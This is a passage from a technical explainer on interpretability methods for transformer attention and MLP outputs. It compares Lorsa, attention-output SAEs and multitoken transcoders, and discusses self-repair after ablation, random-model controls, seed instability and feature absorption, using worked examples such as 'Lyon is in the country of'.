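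Even an equal split between heads doesn't prove superposition. One Lorsa unit performs induction for the word "you" and comes almost equally from heads 5.0 and 5.7. Both are induction heads, so the unit may combine two heads that do similar work and are each interpretable on their own. Evidence from attention-output SAEs has the same problem. When two heads write the same direction, an SAE trained on their combined output can represent it with one feature, whether or not the heads form a single unit.

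### Are Lorsa units easier to understand?

He et al. compared Lorsa units with features of attention-output SAEs of the same size, using 100 of each per layer of Pythia-160M. GPT-4o described each unit or feature from examples and used the description to predict its activations on other text. In a separate test, it described and predicted which source tokens contributed. Across the 12 layers and two tests, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 comparisons and significantly lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

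If the two were equally easy to describe everywhere, about one of 24 comparisons would be significant by chance at the 5 per cent level. Nine were significant, which suggests real differences in some layers, but a 6–3 split is too close to show that either method is better overall.

An arithmetic example shows what the units can reveal. When Llama 3.1 8B reads "36+62=", six Lorsa units bring information about the two numbers to the last token:

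| Number | Layer | What the three units respond to | Only match |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 27 to 43; last digit 4, 5 or 6; last digit 6, 7 or 8 | 36 |
| Second | 15 | 55 to 99; 38 to 63; last digit 2 | 62 |

Each set of three units together identifies a number, but no single unit does. The units for the two numbers are in different layers, so a dictionary for only one of those layers would miss half of the transfer. He et al. found that SAE features follow very similar rules, so an SAE could reveal these rules too. Lorsa adds an attention pattern for each unit, which shows directly where the unit's information came from.

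### What each method shows and costs

All three methods describe an attention output as a sum of single directions. They differ in how they connect each direction to source tokens and heads.

| | Attention-output SAE | Multitoken transcoder | Lorsa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Attention output | Stream entering the layer | Stream entering the layer |
| Attention patterns | Already applied by the model | Fixed mix of the model's patterns | Learned from scratch |
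| Source tokens | Require DFA on each text | Feature has its own activation there | One pattern per unit gives each token's contribution |
| Destination | Feature activation | Amount of the feature that arrives | Unit activation |
| Original heads | Contributions vary by text | Fixed weight for each head | Require a separate estimate |
| Training | One token at a time | Whole texts | Whole texts |

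An SAE feature is not tied to particular heads, so its head shares can change between texts. On "Maria sings because", head 2 supplied 2.4 of the encoder's sum of 3.0. On another text, head 1 could supply the 2.4 and the feature would have the same activation. The label "head 2's feature" would then fit only the first text. To assign a feature to a head, a researcher should therefore look at its head shares over many texts.

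A multitoken transcoder fixes each head's weight, but how much each head carries still depends on its attention. If head 1 placed no attention on the name in another text and head 2 placed 0.8 of its attention there, the transcoder feature in the earlier example would deliver 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, all of it through head 2. Head 1's share would fall from 63 per cent to zero, with the same weights.

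Jermyn and colleagues generally prefer multitoken transcoders because they show activations at both the source and the destination, but found SAEs more convenient to train. Kamath and colleagues decided against using either multitoken transcoders or attention-output SAEs for attribution graphs because errors build up across layers.

Lorsa has eight times as many parameters as the attention layer it replaces. Each unit has about twice as many as an SAE feature because it also needs its share of the query and key weights. Lorsa reconstructs the output less accurately than an SAE does. He and colleagues expected this because an SAE receives the vector it has to reconstruct. Most Lorsa units are inactive, like most features in the attention SAEs that He and colleagues trained. Wang and colleagues found that their initialisation method for SAEs also reduces the number of dead Lorsa units.

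The two methods' errors are correlated in size from token to token and also in direction, so both methods may miss the same features.

### No confirmed case in a language model

Jermyn and colleagues called the single-head comparison a "moderate update" in favour of attention superposition. They said they had become more confident that it occurs across both heads and layers, but they presented all of this as preliminary. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, wrote that they suspect some units are spread over several heads but have "no confirmed example in a real LLM".

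They would be convinced by a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several are examined together, or by a unit hidden in the weak activity of many heads that each seem to do something else when strongly active. They exclude a known group of heads that together determine where to break lines, because each is interpretable on its own. The "you" unit would probably be excluded for the same reason.

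They also suggest splitting a head with several roles into simpler heads and checking that the simpler heads together reproduce the original head's output. The head they describe that handles years, long words and line breaks would be a good candidate. If this worked, it would show that the roles can be separated, but not whether other heads share them.

### Features shared between layers

Jermyn and colleagues tested whether layers share features by training SAEs on value vectors instead of attention outputs. In the 18-layer model, they trained one SAE on layer 4, one on layer 10 and one on both together, choosing these layers because they had the clearest induction heads. At the same error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the two separate SAEs combined. With the same number of active features, its normalised error was about 0.3 lower.

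If every active feature occurred in both layers, a joint dictionary would need half as many active features as two separate ones, because it could count each feature once. The result therefore suggests substantial overlap. But the values in both layers come from the residual stream at the same token, and much of the stream's content at layer 4 may still be present at layer 10. The two sets of values would then share features even if the heads never worked together. The SAE also has no information about whether any head attended to the token, so a shared value feature may never reach another token.

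The comparison also depends on how one combines the errors of the separate SAEs. Jermyn and colleagues added the two normalised errors and divided by $\sqrt{2}$, so two errors of 0.20 give 0.28. If the joint SAE's error is normalised by the total variation in both layers, the comparable figure for two layers with equal variation would be the average, 0.20. Part of the joint SAE's advantage could then come from how the separate errors were combined.

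The researchers consider this significant evidence that attention features can span layers. The success of their cross-layer dictionaries for attention outputs is more directly relevant, because attention outputs contain the information the heads moved. But two layers could move the same information independently, so this success doesn't prove that they work together as one unit.

Public attention SAEs such as those in Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2 each cover one layer, so they would split a feature shared by two layers into two features. Suppose layers 4 and 10 each write 1.5 along the direction for "a woman's name came earlier". Each layer's SAE would have its own feature with an activation of 1.5, although later layers receive a total of 3.0. Ablating one feature would remove only half of the signal, and the model might still predict "she", so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the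 feature doesn't matter.

SAEs trained on single layers could miss weaker signals entirely. If each layer wrote 0.8 and both SAEs had a threshold of 1.0, neither would have an active feature, while a joint SAE with the same threshold would have one at 1.6. Lorsa also works on one layer at a time, so it has the same limitation. When two layers have features that are active on the same tokens and write similar directions, ablating both features at once is a better test of what the shared signal does.

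## Does a feature in a layer's output show what that layer computed?

A feature in an attention or MLP output shows that the layer wrote in a particular direction at a particular token. It doesn't show that the layer computed the information, because an attention head can copy what an earlier MLP derived, and an MLP can repeat what attention just moved to that token. Researchers have to change the layer's input and see whether its output changes to tell whether the layer computed the information or only wrote it.

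### Deriving a fact and copying it

Suppose a model completes "Lyon is in the country of" with "France". At the "Lyon" token, the MLP in layer 3 detects the city and adds 5 along a direction that represents "in France". A head in layer 15 attends from "of" to "Lyon" with a weight of 0.6 and copies that direction unchanged. The layer's attention output at "of" then contains 3 (0.6 × 5) along the direction, and its SAE has an active "in France" feature. Direct feature attribution (DFA) correctly traces the feature to the head and to "Lyon", but the head only copied information that the layer 3 MLP had computed.

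A different mechanism could produce the same feature and the same DFA. The vector at "Lyon" might contain only the city's identity, and the head's OV circuit might map the direction for "Lyon" to the direction for "in France". The head would then derive the fact while moving the information.

The name "Lyon" already determines the country, so "derive" needs a definition. A component derives a fact if it writes a direction that later parts of the model can read as that fact, and its input did not already contain that direction.

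To find out which mechanism the model uses, one can record a run on "Madrid is in the country of" and insert parts of it into the "Lyon" run, keeping the attention patterns fixed. The two changes at the first token affect only the input the head uses to compute its value vector.

| Change to the "Lyon" run | If the MLP derived the fact | If the head derived the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-ablate the head's output at "of" | "In France" disappears | "In France" disappears |
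| Insert the head's "Madrid" output at "of" | Feature changes to "in Spain" | Feature changes to "in Spain" |
| Insert the layer 3 MLP's "Madrid" output at the first token | Feature changes to "in Spain" | Feature stays "in France" |
| Insert everything except that MLP's output at the first token | Feature stays "in France" | Feature changes to "in Spain" |

The changes at the destination confirm that the information passes through the head. They give the same result under both mechanisms, so only the changes at the source can distinguish between them.

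A real model would probably give a mixed result, because several MLPs may each write part of the direction. If inserting the layer 3 MLP's output reduced "in France" from 3.0 to 1.2, that MLP supplied 60 per cent of what the head copied. But it might only have strengthened a direction that layer 1 wrote, so one would also have to check its input. If the tokenizer splits a city's name into pieces, attention has to combine them before any MLP can recognise the city.

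MLPs at the last token need similar checks. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that these MLPs often raise the scores of many possible answers without favouring the correct one, and that this pattern is consistent across subjects. An MLP-output feature that promotes "France" after "Lyon" might therefore promote it just as strongly after "Madrid". Changing the city would reveal this, but a list of the features active on one prompt would not.

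### Heads that compute at the current token

Attention can also transform information without moving it. When Jermyn and colleagues trained multitoken transcoders to predict only the attention output, some features took input only from the current token. They interpret these features as local computation by attention heads. They found many more such features when the transcoders predicted the residual stream after the whole layer, which includes the MLP's output. They studied transcoders and don't report counts, so the share of attention-output SAE features that are local remains unknown.

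Another common type of feature added information from the current token and subtracted information from the previous one. The team isn't sure what these features do, but suggests they may detect changes between tokens, as an edge detector finds changes in an image.

The softmax allows a head to do more at one token than apply a fixed matrix. Suppose a head divides its attention between the current token $i$ and the start marker, whose value vector is close to zero. With $s_{ii}$ and $s_{i0}$ for the two attention scores, the head output is approximately

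$$z_i \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{ii} - s_{i0})}}\; v_i$$

The head passes on 95 per cent of the value vector if the current token's score is higher by 3, and 5 per cent if it is lower by 3. The head therefore writes something when the token meets a condition and almost nothing otherwise, much like a gated neuron.

If direct feature attribution by source position shows that nearly all of a feature's activation comes from the current token, the feature is a candidate for local computation. But the head may only be copying a direction that was already in the residual stream, or an earlier attention layer may have brought the content from another token. Measuring the direction in the stream before the layer would help distinguish these cases. The three main feature families that Kissane and colleagues found carry information from earlier tokens, but other features in an attention dictionary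 may not.

### Later components that cancel or repeat a feature

An attention output can contain a feature that later layers remove. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found this in a four-layer research model. They tracked how much of a head's output $b$ remained in the residual stream $a$ with a measure called the projection ratio:

$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

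For head 0.2, the ratio was about 1 after the head wrote its output and remained there through the next layer. Attention in layer 2 then reduced it to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads together wrote a vector that cancelled about 91 per cent of the original output. When the researchers removed head 0.2's output from these heads' value inputs, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the cancellation was mostly a response to head 0.2's output.

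This can make a head look important when it isn't. Given "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and direct logit attribution credits head 0.2 with favouring "bottom" over "top". Replacing the head's input with unrelated text left this credit almost unchanged, so the head wasn't using the sentence to choose the answer. An SAE could correctly describe what such a head writes, even though most of it never reaches the final prediction. The study covers one head in one small model, so it doesn't show how common this is.

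MLPs can oppose attention too. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on factual prompts, such as which sport an athlete plays. Late MLPs often lowered the score of the most likely answer. When the researchers ablated an attention layer that promoted the answer, these MLPs lowered its score less. A feature in an MLP output that suppresses "France" may therefore be responding to attention having promoted it. The researchers warn that such MLPs may have no clear meaning in terms of the text, because they respond to the model's own computations.

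An MLP may also strengthen what attention wrote. If attention adds 3 units in the "in France" direction and the next MLP adds 2 more, both layers' dictionaries will have an active "in France" feature. One can test whether the MLP depends on attention by replacing the attention output with the one from the "Madrid" run. If the MLP's feature also changes to "in Spain", the MLP was using the attention output.

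### Compensation after an ablation

If ablating a feature barely changes the answer, the feature may still have been important, because later components can make up for the loss. McGrath and colleagues distinguish a component's direct effect on the answer's score, with all other components held fixed, from its total effect, with later components free to respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use the difference to measure self-repair:

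$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head adds 2.0 directly to the score of "France", but ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.6. Self-repair is then −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4, or 70 per cent of the head's direct contribution.

McGrath and colleagues measured how later layers compensate for an ablated layer, ablating one whole attention or MLP layer at a time across 1,209 factual prompts. Compensation was strongest when they ablated middle layers, with changes in later layers restoring about 70 per cent of the lost score. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. When they ablated later layers, more of the compensation came from MLPs suppressing the answer less.

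Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from models in several families and found self-repair on ordinary text. On average, it only partly compensated for the missing head, and the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

Part of the compensation comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head can shorten the residual stream vector, and the normalisation then scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat the figure as rough. How often the vector shortens also depends on the type of ablation. For one head they examined closely, it shortened on all the selected tokens when they replaced the head's output with zeros, and on 91 per cent when they used outputs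 from other texts.

Compensation can occur without another component taking over the removed one's role. If a head adds $x$ to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda found that a few MLP neurons often account for much of the compensation in this way. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this opposition is already present in the intact model and is not a reaction to damage.

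McGrath and colleagues use two simple circuits to show why ablating a component can't establish how much it contributed to the output. In an erasure circuit, a later component always cancels $x$, so the output is zero with or without it. In a backup circuit, a later component supplies the value of $x$ only when $x$ is missing. Removing $x$ changes neither circuit's output, even though $x$ is cancelled in the first and supplies the whole output in the second.

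Real models also appear to have backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies eight known backup heads for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model identified the backups little better than chance, scoring 0.60 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three main name movers were removed scored 0.94. Researchers could test features the same way, by ablating each one both in the intact model and after removing the main route to the answer.

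Compensation also occurs in larger models and with milder damage. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that compensation restored 0.97 logits after ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, with 0.51 of this coming from other heads and MLPs contributing more than before. The paper also reports compensation in Pythia-410M when heads remained active but had less precise weights.

These studies altered heads, layers or weights, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether SAE features show the same effect. Compensation weakens conclusions based on small ablation effects more than those based on large ones. Rushing and Nanda point out that ablations can still identify the most important components, because a few have much larger effects than the rest.

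### Controls with random models and random dictionaries

The tests on "Lyon" and "Madrid" would show how information moves, but they wouldn't show that the SAE's "in France" feature is a unit the model uses. An SAE can find patterns that come from the text or from its own training.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights. In many settings, particularly with larger models, features from trained and random models scored similarly on the fuzzing test, which measures how well a description predicts where a feature is active. A random network can preserve patterns in its input, so an SAE may find interpretable features in a network that has learned nothing.

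The features still differed. In the random models, they mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while in the trained models they became less tied to specific tokens in later layers. An "in France" feature that is active at "of" after French cities but not after Spanish ones can't be responding only to the current token, so it is better evidence of learned computation than a feature for the word "France". Heap and colleagues didn't test attention or MLP outputs, so studies of those sites need control SAEs trained on the same outputs of a randomised model.

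Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. One version had fixed random decoder directions and another had fixed random encoder weights. A third could change its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. They trained these on the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with ordinary SAEs:

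| Measure | With random constraints | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing attributes | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The results show that good scores on these measures are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. But the version with partly adjustable directions could learn a lot. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, which is far more than chance would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions.

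Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent, though all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The recovered features were almost all among the most common, so a dictionary may be least reliable for rare facts.

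Some features have the effects that their weights predict. Liu and Deng selected features whose decoder directions promote a clear group of related tokens in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They removed each feature from the residual stream on a text that activated it strongly, and compared the effect with that of removing a comparable feature without a clear token group. Removing the selected feature changed the score of its top token more in 88 to 100 per cent of these pairs, depending on the layer and model. This is causal evidence about what these directions do, but it doesn't show that another SAE would divide the stream in the same way.

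### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training pairs of SAEs on the same vectors in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE to a feature in the other, and counted it as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match.

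Two SAEs trained on an MLP output in Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. The overlap grew with longer training and shrank with larger dictionaries. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs.

Features found with only one seed were less interpretable on average, but many were still clear, so a feature with a good label may not reappear in an SAE trained with another seed. For example, one feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in the second SAE was unrelated.

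Most of these tests used MLP outputs, some used the residual stream, and none used attention outputs. MLP features overlapped more than residual-stream features in GPT-2 and SmolLM, but not in Pythia, so the results don't show that one site is generally more stable. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as a useful way to divide up a vector rather than as a complete list of the model's features.

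A claim about mechanism can hold even if an SAE trained with a different seed learns different features. If inserting the "Madrid" attention output changes the answer to "Spain", the layer carried the country information, however an SAE divides it. The claim that a particular "in France" feature carried that information is less secure and needs to be tested again with a second SAE.

### Split, absorbed and missing features

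A larger dictionary may replace one broad feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Instead of one "in France" feature, it might have separate features for French cities, rivers and companies. All of them could rely on the same information in the model, so counting active features can't show how many separate things a layer wrote.

In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may stay inactive on "lion" because a separate "lion" feature is active. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose an attention output has a component of 3 along each of two perpendicular directions, "Lyon" and "in France". Separate features for the two directions need a total activation of 6. A single feature pointing halfway between them needs only about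 4.2 and reconstructs the vector just as well.

The SAE might then have an active "Lyon" feature and an inactive "in France" feature. A researcher could wrongly conclude that attention moved only the city's name and that a later MLP computed the country. To avoid this mistake, the researcher can look for the country information without the SAE, for example by comparing average attention outputs after French and Spanish cities.

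Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their MLP SAEs, but they caution that the usual test for it was mostly developed for the residual stream and may not suit MLPs. Their result does not cover attention outputs. Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained so that smaller parts of the dictionary work on their own, have reduced absorption, and the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries use a version of this method.

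Information can also be missing from the features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to detect harmful requests from the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B. On unfamiliar kinds of prompts, probes trained on SAE reconstructions did significantly worse than probes trained on the original vectors, so the SAEs had lost some of the relevant information.

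The same could happen at other sites, since the reconstruction error in an attention or MLP output can be large. One can test this by inserting only the reconstruction error from the "Madrid" run. If the answer moves towards "Spain", the error contains country information that the features do not capture.

### Are SAEs still worth using?

Smith and colleagues ran the probing experiment to test whether SAEs could compete with other methods on a practical task. In 2025 they explained why Google DeepMind's interpretability team was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Linear probes on the original vectors detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even with types of jailbreak absent from the training data. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training set. A probe on about 20 features worked on familiar kinds of prompts but did distinctly worse on new ones. Training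 the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap with probes on the original vectors.

The team said this result alone would not have changed its priorities. It also cited other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and known problems such as absorption. Given how much work had gone into SAEs, the team had expected them to clearly beat simpler methods in more cases. It concluded that SAEs and related methods, including transcoders, were unlikely to transform interpretability soon.

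Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view of probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. SAEs at first seemed useful for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results. The paper doesn't rule out other uses for SAEs.

Smith and colleagues still see a role for SAEs in exploring unexplained behaviour. SAE features quickly showed them that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, though they think they could have found this in other ways. Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend a similar role in the title of their 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites. Google DeepMind also released Gemma Scope 2 after lowering the priority of SAE research,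 hoping that others would find it useful.

The probing results are most relevant when a researcher already knows what to look for and has labelled examples. A probe for harmful requests can't reveal that a layer is responding to something nobody thought to label. Attention features, however, gave researchers a new hypothesis about "and" in indirect object identification. Researchers who use SAEs to form hypotheses and other methods to test them therefore avoid many of the problems found in the negative results.

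### Which evidence supports which claim?

In the Lyon example, "attention computed that the city is in France" could mean several things, each requiring different evidence. The last claim in the table also depends on how one treats compensation by later components. If an ablation changes the answer only when those components are frozen, the model normally uses the feature but can give the same answer without it.

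| Claim | Evidence required | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Content present:** the vector at "of" contains "in France" | The feature or a probe separates French from other cities on new prompts that end in the same word | A plausible label from a few texts |
| **Written here:** layer 15 attention wrote it at "of" | The direction appears in the attention output itself, and a comparison with the incoming stream shows whether the layer added or strengthened it | A feature in the residual stream after the layer |
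| **Moved from there:** it came from "Lyon" | DFA points to that token, and replacing its value vector with the attention pattern fixed changes the feature | A high attention weight on "Lyon" |
| **Derived here:** the layer 3 MLP worked out the country | The direction is absent from the MLP's input and present in its output, and replacing that output changes the country the head copies | An active "in France" feature in the MLP output |
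| **Necessary for the behaviour:** the model needs the feature to answer "France" | Removing the feature lowers the answer's score on many prompts while later components respond freely, and does so with more than one type of ablation | A large direct contribution to the score |
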